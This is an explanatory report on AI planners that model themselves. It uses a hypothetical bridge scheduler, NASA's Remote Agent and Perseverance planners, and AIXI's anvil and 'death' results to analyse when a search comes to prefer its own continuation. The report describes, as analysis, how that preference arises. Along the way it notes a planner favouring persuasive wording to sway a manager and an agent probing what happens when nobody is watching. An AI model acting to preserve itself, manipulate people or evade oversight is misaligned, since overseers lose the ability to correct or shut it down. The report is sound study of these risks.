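# AI planners whose world models include the planner itself

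## What it means for a planner's model to contain the planner

An AI planner is a computer system that looks for a good course of action before anyone takes it. It generates candidate plans, predicts the result of carrying out each one, scores each prediction, and returns the plan with the best score. Chess programs and the schedulers aboard some spacecraft work roughly this way, and engineers now also build planners on top of language models.

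Planners often predict only the outside world, such as roads or positions on a board, but some also predict things about themselves. A system that advises a firm may have to predict whether the managers will follow its advice, and a scheduler may have to set aside computer time for its own next run. Once a planner's predictions include the planner itself, two candidate plans can differ in how they affect it, and this difference can decide which plan it chooses. A plan that leaves the planner running may score higher than one that switches it off, even though nobody wrote a rule favouring the planner's survival.

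Researchers who study the risks of AI are interested in planners that model themselves because of a well-known argument that systems with very different goals would nearly all have reason to preserve themselves. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces this argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Such a reason can affect a plan only if the planner's predictions include the planner in some form. There are several such forms, most of which do not lead to self-preservation.

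### The parts of a plan search

The search for a plan has three working parts. A candidate generator proposes plans. A world model predicts what will happen if someone carries out a given plan. An outcome score is the number that the system gives to a plan according to the predicted state of the world, for instance the probability that a bridge is finished on time. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the simplest kind of optimisation as "arg max", an operation that takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. For a plan search with uncertain outcomes the function is

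f(p) = Σ P(o | p) · S(o),

where p is a candidate plan, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, the world model supplies the probabilities P(o | p), and S is the outcome score.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, draws a similar line between prediction and choice. In the survey, a world model predicts the next state from a state and an action, while an agent selects actions for an objective. The survey calls a model a simulator if it can chain these predictions over many steps and still respect the laws of its domain. An agent needs a simulator to compare whole sequences of actions. Because the model is separate from the score used to rank plans, an engineer can change either one without changing the other. Facts about the planner belong in the model, but the score determines whether they affect the choice of plan.

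*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that completes tasks by calling outside software tools. Before making any real call, the agent gets a simulated result from a world model and uses it to revise its plan. It stores each call with its simulated result. A language model or a tree-search algorithm then selects the best plan from this store, and the output is a list of tool calls with their parameters.

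A system can respond to its surroundings without being a planner. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts as planners MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game to plan its moves, and, more tentatively, various self-driving cars. It excludes thermostats, and it treats pulling one's hand off a hot stove as a reflex, since no plan comes between the heat and the movement.

The planner also doesn't have to be the one that acts. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes design and planning services that formulate and simulate candidate designs, then score them against a client's objectives and constraints. The service returns a set of options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and people decide which to carry out.

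Plans also differ in how much they rely on the planner afterwards. An open-loop plan is a fixed list of steps, such as a printed recipe, that people or machines can carry out without consulting the planner again. Directions from a navigation program that recalculates after a wrong turn are not open-loop. If an open-loop plan settles the whole outcome, running the planner again later cannot improve that outcome.

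### What the model may hold about the planner

The self-model is the part of the world model that represents the planner. The idea is old in AI. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes the conventional "deliberative" agent as a planner and a world model, and notes that the model often includes the agent itself. A warehouse robot, for example, cannot plan a path between two shelves unless its model includes its own position and width. A self-model this limited does not give the robot's planner any interests of its own.

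Suppose a construction firm schedules work on a bridge using a planner that runs on a server in the site office. The world model might then include facts about the planner's hardware, its outputs and people's reactions to them, its choices, or its later runs.

An entry for the planner's hardware would cover the server, its power supply and its network cable. With only this entry, the model can predict that a plan that cuts power to the site office will stop the server, but not how that will affect the bridge, because the server is just another object on the site with no link to the bridge.

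A planner's outputs affect the world through the people who read them. The site manager may follow a proposed schedule, change it or throw it away, and a good world model could predict which. The effect of this prediction on the search depends on how plans are scored. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.9 if the manager accepted it, and she accepts it with probability 0.5. Plan B would succeed with probability 0.7, and she accepts it with probability 0.9. If she rejects either plan, she goes back to an old schedule that succeeds with probability 0.4. If the score counts the chance of acceptance, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. The search returns B, and it would also favour any change of wording that made the manager more likely to agree. Drexler proposes scoring advice on the condition that the client accepts it. A then scores 0.9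 and B scores 0.7, so the search returns A, and more persuasive wording does not raise a plan's score. He concedes that competition between developers may favour persuasive systems anyway.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that, for an agent inside the environment it models, the agent's own future action is just another fact about that environment. But if the model already includes the fact that the planner will return plan A, then its prediction for plan B is about a case the model has ruled out, and it is unclear what comparing the two plans means. Much of the theory of rational agents avoids this difficulty by assuming an agent-environment boundary, where the planner is outside the world it models and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs.

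A later run is a future use of the same planner, whether or not it keeps any memory of the present run. The bridge planner's model might predict that the manager will run the planner again on day 40 with fresh survey data, and that the new schedule will be better than the old one. Predictions like these can give the planner an interest in its own continuation, but only if the model links the candidate plan to the power supply, the power supply to the server, the server to the run on day 40, and that run to the bridge. If any link is missing, the model does not predict that cutting the power would be worse for the bridge.

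### Describing a planner and knowing that one is that planner

A world model can represent all of this in the third person. It can include the facts that a planner runs on that server and that the manager consults the planner when the schedule slips, without including the fact that this planner is the one now doing the search.

Philosophers discuss the gap as a matter of self-locating, or *de se*, belief. The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped to see to the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

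According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, the two most prominent accounts of such beliefs are Perry's and David Lewis's. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated in the third person, but neither knows which god he is. He concluded that the content of a self-locating belief is a world with a marked position in it, because a description of the world alone would not tell either god which one he is. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, contrasts what he calls the received view, that such attitudes pose a special challenge, with a sceptical view. A sceptic can reply that Perry's ignorance resembles that of someone who has not realised that the morning star is the evening star. In both cases, on this view, there are two ways of thinking about one thing, and the first-person perspective adds no new problem.

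Much of this dispute can stay open for a plan search, because a planner can favor plans that keep it running without knowing that the machine in those plans is itself. If, in the model, the planner in the site office would help after a flood, then a plan that keeps that planner running scores higher. A second planner in another city, with the same model and scoring rule, would rank the plans in the same order.

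A planner does need self-knowledge to predict the effects of its own output. Its model must equate "the schedule that the site-office planner will return" with the candidate the planner is now evaluating. Otherwise, the model treats the schedule as something another machine will determine. Self-knowledge also matters when several copies of a planner run at once, because a description that fits all of them does not specify which one a candidate plan would switch off.

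### Continuation value and the bridge

A planner's continuation value is the predicted score if it can run again minus the predicted score if it cannot, all else equal.

Take the bridge again. The firm must finish it by day 100, and the score is the probability that it does so. The world model gives a probability of 0.4 to a disruption, such as a flood or a failed delivery. Without a disruption, the firm succeeds with probability 0.9. After a disruption, the probability is 0.8 if the planner can run again and draw up a new schedule, and 0.3 if it cannot and the crew has to improvise. Now let two candidate plans differ only in the route of a trench. One route leaves the site-office server connected, and the other cuts its power for good. The scores are

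planner can run again: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

planner cannot run again: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

and continuation is worth 0.20. The search returns the plan that spares the server. The term for the undisturbed case cancels, so in general the continuation value here is q(a − b), where q is the probability of a disruption and a and b are the chances of success after one, with and without the planner.

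The formula shows that the effect is limited. If the longer trench delayed the work and lowered the chance of success by 0.05, the search would still choose it, since 0.81 is greater than 0.66. If it lowered the chance by 0.25, the search would cut the power, since 0.61 is less than 0.66. If the probability of a disruption were 0.05 instead of 0.4, continuation would be worth only 0.025. If the original plan told the crew what to do after a flood, and so raised their unaided chance from 0.3 to 0.7, continuation would be worth only 0.04.

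Substitutes change the result more sharply. Suppose the site has room for one planner and, if the present one is lost, the firm will install an equally good one. The chance of success after a disruption is then 0.8 either way, so the continuation value is zero. If the replacement is better and would reach 0.85, losing the present planner gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88. The continuation value is then −0.02, and the search favours the plan that gets the planner replaced.

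The remaining possibility is that the world model has no entry for the planner. It then uses the same probability of success after a disruption, say 0.5, for both trenches.

| What the world model holds | Score if the planner can run again | Score if it cannot | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful planner and no substitute | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| An equally good replacement | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
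| A better replacement | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| No entry for the planner | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

The zeros in the second and last rows have different causes. In the second row, the planner has an equally good replacement, so the model correctly predicts that losing the planner would do no harm. In the last row, the model has no entry for the planner, so the two plans tie at 0.74 and some irrelevant detail of the search breaks the tie. If the search returns the plan that cuts the power, and no substitute exists, the firm's real chance is 0.66. Leaving the planner out of the model removes the preference for keeping it running, but it also means the prediction ignores the planner's usefulness.

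### Four questions for any planner

Changing one assumption at a time in the bridge example gives four questions to ask about any planner. The questions and this use of continuation value are this report's own framework, not an established test.

1. What does the world model hold about the planner?
2. Can candidate plans affect that?
3. Does the score count outcomes that a later run would influence?
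4. Is there a substitute?

A planner may have a large continuation value and still return exactly the plans it would return without one, if none of the candidate plans can affect whether it runs again. For example, if the server were moved to a data centre in another city, nothing on the building site could affect it. A later run would still be worth 0.20 to the bridge, but every candidate plan would include that benefit, so it would not affect the choice between them.

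Suppose the score counted only the work finished by day 10, and the manager would not run the planner again before then. A run on day 40 could not change the score, however much it helped the bridge. The same is true when the score extends to day 100 but an open-loop plan determines everything the score counts.

All four questions concern the world as the model represents it. If a replacement is available but the model does not include it, the search will favour the present planner just as if no replacement existed. The model can also make the opposite error and include a replacement that does not actually work.

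### Instrumental and final preferences

Here, saying that a search has a preference means only that it ranks some plans above others. The bridge planner's preference for continuing is instrumental, because it favours continuation only for raising the score of some other outcome. A final preference favours something for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with human-like motivation often give final value to their own survival, but designers can build artificial agents that give it none. He argues that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, such agents would still care somewhat about survival as a means to their other goals.

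Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, remarked in an online discussion that the usual worry about self-preserving AI starts from preferences about the world in the distant future rather than about oneself. In his example, an agent that wants there to be many paperclips in the future protects the computers it runs on if and only if doing so is likely to lead to more paperclips. On his view, what the agent counts as part of itself plays no role. He gives the example of his toenail, which he thinks of as part of himself but is happy to clip.

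The bridge example is consistent with Byrnes's account of where the preference comes from. No part of the score refers to the planner, and the 0.20 comes entirely from the bridge. The planner has a self-model in the wide sense used here, because its world model includes the server and what a later run would do. It doesn't need what Byrnes has in mind, which is a sense of what belongs to oneself.

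The firm could also write a final preference into the score by adding a bonus of 0.05 to any plan under which the present planner is still running on day 100. Continuation is then worth 0.25 without a substitute, 0.05 with an equally good one and 0.03 with the better one. An observer can't tell from the number alone which kind of preference produced it. A substitute helps to separate them, because a good replacement shrinks or removes the instrumental part but leaves the bonus unchanged.

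The test is imperfect, however. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so preserving one particular implementation need not be an important instrumental value for them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, agrees that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but he expects each copy usually to preserve itself anyway, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the others'. To add such doubt to the bridge example, we can remove the bonus and have the model assign a probability of 0.1 to the equally good replacement serving some other aim, in which case the crew's chance of success after a disruption is again 0.3. The expected chance of success with the replacement is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and continuation is worth 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.02. An observer who saw the search favour the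 present planner by that margin, even with a replacement available, could easily mistake it for a small bonus on survival.

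## Spacecraft planners that schedule their own next run

The bridge planner is hypothetical, but NASA has flown two planners whose world models include something about the planner itself. Remote Agent, an experimental control program, ran the Deep Space One probe for two days in May 1999. The Perseverance rover's onboard planner has scheduled the rover's work on Mars since October 2023. Each planner had to share a slow computer with the software that kept the spacecraft safe, so engineers had to budget for planning as they did for fuel or battery charge.

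### Remote Agent and the cost of planning

Pell, Gat and colleagues (1997), in *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft*, described the design of Remote Agent before the launch. Its planner worked out a schedule of activities, and a separate program, the executive, carried the schedule out. The planner shared its processor with the executive, the fault-detection software and the control loops that steered the spacecraft. The spacecraft also had to keep operating while the planner worked. Making room for a planning run therefore meant suspending or postponing many other activities.

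Planning runs took one to four hours from request to finished plan on a shared 20 MHz processor, according to Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues in *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution*. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, say the processor ran at 25 MHz and Remote Agent could use at most 45% of it.

Uncertainty was a reason to plan often. After an engine burn, for example, the system could not be sure how much thrust had built up, so it could not reliably plan many burns ahead. But each planning run used resources, so the designers chose a compromise in which plans typically covered two weeks, a period that Pell and colleagues call a scheduling horizon.

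They solved this by making the next planning run a task in the current plan, alongside the turns and engine burns. When the executive reached this task, it would send the planner the current plan, with notes on the decisions made so far, and request a plan for the next two weeks. The planner would use the rest of the current plan to predict the spacecraft's state, then extend that plan. Meanwhile, the executive would carry out the remaining activities, and it would have the new plan by the time the current one ended. An engine burn could last three months and continue through several plans without a break.

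The planner's self-model is an entry for a later run that specifies when the run happens and what it displaces. This lets the planner schedule its next run for when it will interfere least with other work.

A plan could also fail partway through. The executive would then put the spacecraft into a stable state called standby mode, send the planner a description of that state and request a new plan. Pell and colleagues warn that if a plan failed during a comet encounter, the mission would lose all the science from the encounter, because the comet would be out of sight before the planner could finish.

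They therefore designed plans that could still work after a surprise without a new planning run. Activities had flexible start and end times, so if the engine did not start at the first attempt, the executive could try again within the time allowed. Like the flood instructions for the bridge crew, this flexibility makes another run of the planner less valuable.

### Why the model must include the planner, and what flew

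In their proposal for a successor to Remote Agent, Muscettola and colleagues explain why the model needs an entry for the planner. In the successor, a planner can run after an error or ahead of an expected problem. The architecture has no special mechanism for calling it ahead of time, so this happens only when the plan contains a task that calls it. The model therefore needs a timeline for these tasks. A timeline is a row of the schedule that records how one thing, such as the direction the spacecraft points, changes over time.

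The model could then include an estimate of how long planning takes and a rule against planning during other heavy computation. Each planned call happens only if the previous run put a task in the plan to call the planner again. If a run leaves this task out, the planner will not run again until something goes wrong.

The successor would also treat standby as an ordinary part of the model. If the planner could not solve a problem quickly, it could schedule standby to allow time for a longer computation.

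Deep Space One flew an earlier and simpler system, but its model did include the planner. Jónsson and colleagues list 18 timelines in the flight model, including one named "Planner" that was used to schedule when the executive could request the next plan. This self-model was very small, with two kinds of entry and two constraints, compared with seven kinds of entry and 14 constraints for the camera.

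The planner first ran on the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. Jónsson and colleagues do not report whether a task on the Planner timeline ever triggered a run in flight, or whether Remote Agent replanned from standby. The design allowed for the years of operation without contact with Earth that Pell and colleagues had expected, but these never took place.

### Perseverance and the sleep of its own computer

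Operators of earlier Mars rovers sent up a fixed master sequence, which set the time of every activity and sleep period. To be safe, they allowed more time and energy than most activities needed. Perseverance used the same method until 5 October 2023, when it switched to an onboard planner. Parjan and Gaines describe the new method in *In OBP We Trust*. Operators send a list of activities with priorities, permitted times and other constraints, and the planner works out the schedule. It also decides when to heat the rover's instruments and when the rover's computer should sleep and wake.

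*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and Agrawal, 2019) explains why the rover has to sleep. Its generator supplies steady power, but the computer uses more than this when it is awake, even if it is idle, so the battery gains charge only during sleep. However, most activities need the computer to be awake. The planner does too, so it cannot run during any period of sleep in the schedule.

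The planner predicts the effects of a schedule with timelines for battery charge, power use, data volume and other limited resources. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) shows that these timelines include the rover's wakeups and shutdowns along with its activities and their heating. Time awake lowers the predicted charge, and a schedule is acceptable only if the charge stays above a set minimum.

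Perseverance's planner takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one at a permitted time close to its preferred time, and never moves it afterwards. Remote Agent's planner could undo earlier choices, but it returned the first valid plan it found, so in effect it scored plans only as valid or invalid. Unlike the ideal plan search, neither planner compares a set of complete plans and returns the one with the highest score.

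### Whether a planning run is an activity

The engineers call each run of the rover's planner a scheduling cycle. A cycle starts when a new plan takes effect, the rover wakes, an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time, or a timer runs out (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*). While awake, the rover revises its schedule about once an hour.

This suggests that a planning cycle is not itself an activity in the schedule. Chi and colleagues list heating and awake periods as what the planner adds to the operators' activities, but do not list planning. None of these engineers says outright that cycles are left out of the schedule, but events start the cycles, and no published description mentions a planning slot like Remote Agent's.

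The planner allows for the time it takes to run. An activity due to start immediately would already be late by the time a planning cycle finished, so the planner may not schedule new activities to start within a short period called the commit window. A separate program, the plan controller, manages the activities already committed for that period.

The commit window has a fixed length. Reich and Chien describe a more elaborate self-model that used the number of activities, the heating they needed and the length of the previous cycle to predict how long a cycle would take. The planner could have used these predictions to adjust the window each time, but the engineers decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

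Gaines reports that in its first year of regular use, the planner executed more than 200 plans and ran over 6,500 scheduling cycles, which took 6 seconds each on average. Reich and Chien counted 257 plans and 6,917 cycles over the 429 sols, or Martian days, up to 29 January 2025. That is about 16 cycles per sol, or roughly a minute and a half of planning at 6 seconds each. Remote Agent needed hours to make a single plan, which is probably why its model reserved time for planning and the rover's does not.

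### One schedule, step by step

A simplified example shows how the planner schedules its own shutdown. The durations are Chi and colleagues' baseline values: 10 minutes to shut down, at least 20 minutes asleep and 5 minutes to wake. The battery figures and activities are invented, and the example leaves out heating.

Suppose the generator adds 4 percentage points of charge per hour and the computer uses 10 per hour when awake. An idle rover then loses 6 points per hour awake and gains 4 asleep. Waking and shutting down count as time awake. The charge is 60% at 10:00, when the rover is already awake, and must not fall below 40%.

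The drive has the highest priority. It lasts from 10:00 to 11:00 and uses 8 points on top of the computer's own use, which leaves the charge at 46%. Half an hour of photography is next, preferably starting at 14:00, and it uses 2 extra points. Staying awake until then would reduce the charge to 28%, which is not allowed. The gap is long enough for a separate period of sleep, so the planner schedules a shutdown after the drive and a wakeup before the photography.

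| Time | Rover | Charge at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–11:00 | Drive | 46% |
| 11:00–11:10 | Shutdown | 45% |
| 11:10–13:55 | Asleep | 56% |
| 13:55–14:00 | Wakeup | 55.5% |
| 14:00–14:30 | Photography | 50.5% |
| 14:30–14:40 | Shutdown | 49.5% |

The third activity is a ten-minute weather measurement that should preferably start at 11:20 and uses 1 extra percentage point of charge. If the rover shut down at 11:00, it could not be awake again until 11:35. The planner therefore keeps the rover awake until 11:30 and starts the shutdown then. The charge is 41% when the rover falls asleep at 11:40 and 44.5% when the photography ends. Both are above the minimum, so the planner accepts the change. If the day had begun at 58%, the charge would have fallen to 39%, and the planner would have had to find another time for the measurement or drop it.

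Now suppose the photography ends 12 minutes early, at 14:18, which is early enough to start a new scheduling cycle. The planner runs for a few seconds. No remaining activity needs the computer it runs on, so the new schedule brings that computer's shutdown forward. Sleeping for those 12 minutes instead of idling leaves the battery 2 points higher.

Sleep only pauses the planner, since the next wakeup starts another cycle. The planner would schedule the same shutdown even if waking did not start one, because its model predicts how much energy the computer will use but not what another cycle would improve.

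### The four questions

The two systems give different answers to some of the four questions.

| Question | Remote Agent | Perseverance's planner |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model hold about the planner? | When the executive can request the next plan | When the planner's computer is awake and how much energy it uses |
| Can candidate plans affect that? | Yes, by moving the next run | Yes, by moving sleep and wakeups |
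| Does the score count outcomes that a later run would influence? | No, the next run plans the following period | Yes, but the model does not predict that influence |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, commands from Earth | Yes, a master sequence from Earth |

The third row shows why neither planner assigns any continuation value to itself. Remote Agent's search checks whether a plan is valid for the current horizon, and the next run matters mainly after that horizon ends. On Perseverance, later cycles change which activities in the current plan get done, but the model assumes the rover will carry out the present schedule unchanged.

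Gaines reports that the rover's planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year. The planner's search does not account for this benefit. The rover's model tracks the planner's computer closely, but it does not link the computer to a later run, or that run to better results. In this respect, the planner resembles the bridge planner whose model left out the planner itself.

### Whether a required planning task is a preference

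Remote Agent's planning task comes closest to a preference for running again. If the model rejects any plan without a slot for the next run, the search ranks every plan that has the slot above every plan that lacks it, which is a preference in the thin sense used here. The planner may even include the slot at the expense of an observation.

The engineers included this requirement because they expected it to help the mission, but they put only the requirement into the model, not the reason for it. The search therefore does not derive this preference from a prediction that the mission will go better. If the ground team offered a better plan for the next two weeks, the requirement would still hold until someone removed it. By the substitute test from the bridge example, the preference looks more like a final one than an instrumental one.

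Remote Agent's requirement is still much weaker than the bridge planner's bonus for being in operation on day 100. That bonus depended on the predicted state of the world, so anything that made the planner's survival more likely would raise the score. Remote Agent's requirement concerns only what the plan contains, much like a rule that every set of minutes must end with the date of the next meeting. Once the plan has a slot for the next run, protecting that run from interference or adding a second one does not satisfy the requirement any better.

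### Why neither system resists shutdown

People could stop both planners, and both did stop for a time. Early on 18 May 1999, Remote Agent stopped commanding Deep Space One because of a fault in the executive. Jónsson and colleagues report that engineers traced the fault in about ten hours, then prepared a new six-hour test and started it on 21 May. On Mars, operators went back to master sequences from 8 November to 1 December 2023, during solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. Neither planner had a role in deciding whether it would run again.

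Part of the reason is the limits engineers placed on the rover's planner. It cannot move the rover's communication windows with Earth. Its requests to sleep or wake go through the same program as commands from the ground, with the same checks to make sure sleep will not interfere with communication. Separate fault monitors watch the battery, the temperatures and the planner's own errors. Gaines notes that most of these protections already guarded the rover against mistaken commands from people.

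The limits matter less because the search has no tendency to push against them. The model does not represent the operators' decision to use the planner or set it aside. The planner can schedule only the activities on the operators' list, along with heating and sleep, and the model does not connect any of these to that decision. Even if it did, a schedule that kept the planner in use would score no better, since the model assigns no benefit to later cycles.

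The good behaviour of these two systems is therefore weak evidence about planners with fuller models. Suppose engineers gave the rover's planner an estimate of how much another cycle would improve the schedule. In the invented figures above, a separate wakeup and shutdown take 15 minutes and use 2.5 points more charge than staying asleep. If the estimated improvement outweighed that time and charge, the planner would schedule a wakeup just to run again. The search itself would then have computed an instrumental preference for running again. The planner would still not resist the operators, because no activity on their list would have any predicted effect on whether they kept using it.

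## AIXI, an ideal planner that stands outside its own model

The rover's planner had a model of its own computer but not of what its later runs would achieve. AIXI, by definition, has no model of itself. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, but its formula is exact, so theorists can prove what happens when a very capable planner leaves itself out of its world model.

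### The formula, part by part

AIXI interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it sends an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take in actions and put out percepts. Demski and Garrabrant give the formula for its action at step k as

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

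where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and q is a program. The last sum covers every program that outputs exactly the listed percepts when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Some of those percepts have already occurred, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts AIXI's experience. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, which favours simple explanations.

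The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step k to the last step m, called the horizon. Rewards after the horizon do not count. In front of the bracket, the formula alternates between Σ, which averages over the percepts the environment might send, and max, which picks the best action given the percepts received so far.

Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, and one is two bits longer than the other. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, which normalizes to 0.8 for the shorter program and 0.2 for the longer. Two steps remain, and AIXI can press a left or a right button at each. Under the shorter program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Under the longer program, the rewards are reversed. Pressing left first gives an expected reward of 0.8 and shows which program is correct, so AIXI can then choose the button that gives 1, for an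 expected total of 1.8. The open-loop plan "left, left" has an expected total of 1.6.

The extra 0.2 comes from the inner max, which stands for a choice that AIXI will make later. The formula assigns a probability to every response of the environment but not to whether AIXI will still be there to make that choice. Fox explains in *Anvil Problem* that the definition assumes AIXI will go on choosing the best action up to the horizon, even if someone has destroyed or altered the machine that does the choosing.

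AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent achieves a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted in this way, though another agent may do better in a particular one.

### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

Using the formula requires knowing which programs produce which percepts, but some programs run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no algorithm can even make a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions. Such an algorithm does exist for a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin, however small, of the best expected reward.

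All of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that an ordinary computer can run. No such program can reproduce AIXI's choices, so no hypothesis describes a world with AIXI inside it. A bounded version called AIXItl, which a large enough computer could run, also can't model itself. It considers only programs up to a length l that take at most a time t per step. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, points out that a program that reproduced AIXItl would need roughly t·2^l of computation, which exceeds that time limit.

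Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the agent-environment boundary with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it. She can therefore reason about and improve herself, but she can also be harmed. AIXI is an exact theory of agents like Alexei, but no comparable theory exists for agents like Emmy.

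They object that AIXI defines rational action only for an agent much larger than its environment. They accept that it is impossible to run, since a theory may idealise. The known guarantees for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Without realizability, an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth for ever, though AIXI would still predict almost as well as any computable predictor.

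The omission is fairly narrow. One of AIXI's programs can describe a room with a computer in it, down to the wiring, but no program can represent the fact that smashing this computer would stop the max operations in AIXI's formula.

### The anvil

Fox traces the standard example to a 2008 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, who predicted that AIXI would one day drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". Suppose engineers build a close approximation to AIXI and give it a robot arm and an anvil. Ten steps remain, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 at each step if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 5.

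The agent has never dropped an anvil on the computer that runs it. Programs with a combined weight of 0.9 predict that the rewards would continue as before, for a total of 5. The other programs, with a combined weight of 0.1, predict that the impact would reveal a way to earn 1 at each of the nine later steps, for a total of 9.5. Dropping the anvil scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 5.45, so the agent drops it. In reality, the computer breaks and the agent earns nothing.

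The formula can avoid this result, because a program can predict that every reward after the impact will be zero. If such programs had a weight of 0.1 and the other programs' weights shrank in proportion, dropping the anvil would score 0.9 × 5.45 = 4.9, and the agent would not drop it. The outcome depends on whether experience short of destruction can give these programs enough weight.

*The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion for teaching AIXI to avoid danger. A person watches the agent and lowers its reward a little as it lifts the anvil or approaches a volcano. AIXI generalises very well, so after several such dangers it should predict the next one. The dialogue objects that the agent has learned only about small, temporary losses, so it may still give some weight to a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. It may also notice that the losses come from a person pressing a button,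 and find out what happens when nobody is watching.

AIXI could learn more from damage to its body. If a blow to the camera removes some of its observations, or a broken motor makes its actions less effective, AIXI can learn to avoid such damage because it reduces reward. A commenter on the dialogue reported Hutter's view that the anvil problem will not matter in practice, because an agent with a camera can watch its own actions and build a model of its hardware from what it sees. That model would leave out the part of the hardware that produces the actions. Fox also mentions an argument that the problem may disappear in practice if theorists redefine how AIXI treats past actions that it would not have chosen. Engineers could then tamper harmlessly with the computer, and the agent could learn that physical interference changes what its body does.

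Some of the danger has nothing to do with self-models. One parent replied to the dialogue that unsupervised children would kill themselves by the same kind of mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) formalizes this point. An agent that is certain to become optimal in the long run, whatever its environment, has to keep trying everything. Under mild assumptions, it ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The theorem does not cover AIXI, which sometimes stops exploring too soon to become optimal, but it would cover an agent with a perfect description of its own hardware.

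A person who has never had a head injury can learn about them from other people's injuries. The dialogue argues that AIXI cannot learn this way from seeing other machines break, because it has no self-model and so cannot count itself as one of them.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI does have something that could stand for its own end. Because some of its programs stop producing percepts, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the shortfall is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For a world model ν, a history h and an action a, the chance of death is

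L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. If the model gives 0.6 to a light coming on and 0.3 to the light staying off, the chance of death is 0.1. By death they mean that no more percepts arrive and the agent takes no more actions.

They then prove that this kind of death has the same value to the agent as a permanent state in which every reward is 0. Nobody chose that number. It follows from the arithmetic, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum. (The formula above ignores every program that stops before the horizon, including any reward it pays first. Martin and colleagues use a version that counts rewards up to the moment of death.)

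Adding the same amount to every reward does not normally change a planner's choices, but it can when the agent can die. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has three steps left. A cautious action leads to a reward of 0.4 at each step. A risky one gives a reward of 0.9 immediately, and then the agent dies.

| Reward scale | Cautious action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, from 0 to 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Cautious |
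| Every reward lowered by 1 | −1.8 | −0.1 | Risky |
| Lowered by 1, death included as an explicit state | −1.8 | −0.1 − 1 − 1 = −2.1 | Cautious |

In the second row, the change lowers the total of the cautious stream by 3 but that of the risky one by only 1, because there are no rewards to lower after death. In the third row, the engineer has included death in the model as a state with its own reward. That reward falls along with the others, and the cautious action keeps its lead of 0.3.

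Martin and colleagues prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative, it always takes such an action when one is available. They say the reward range sets the agent's "self-preservation drive". Adding a constant to every reward therefore works like the bonus for staying in operation in the bridge example. In the table, the preference switches once the rewards fall by more than 0.15.

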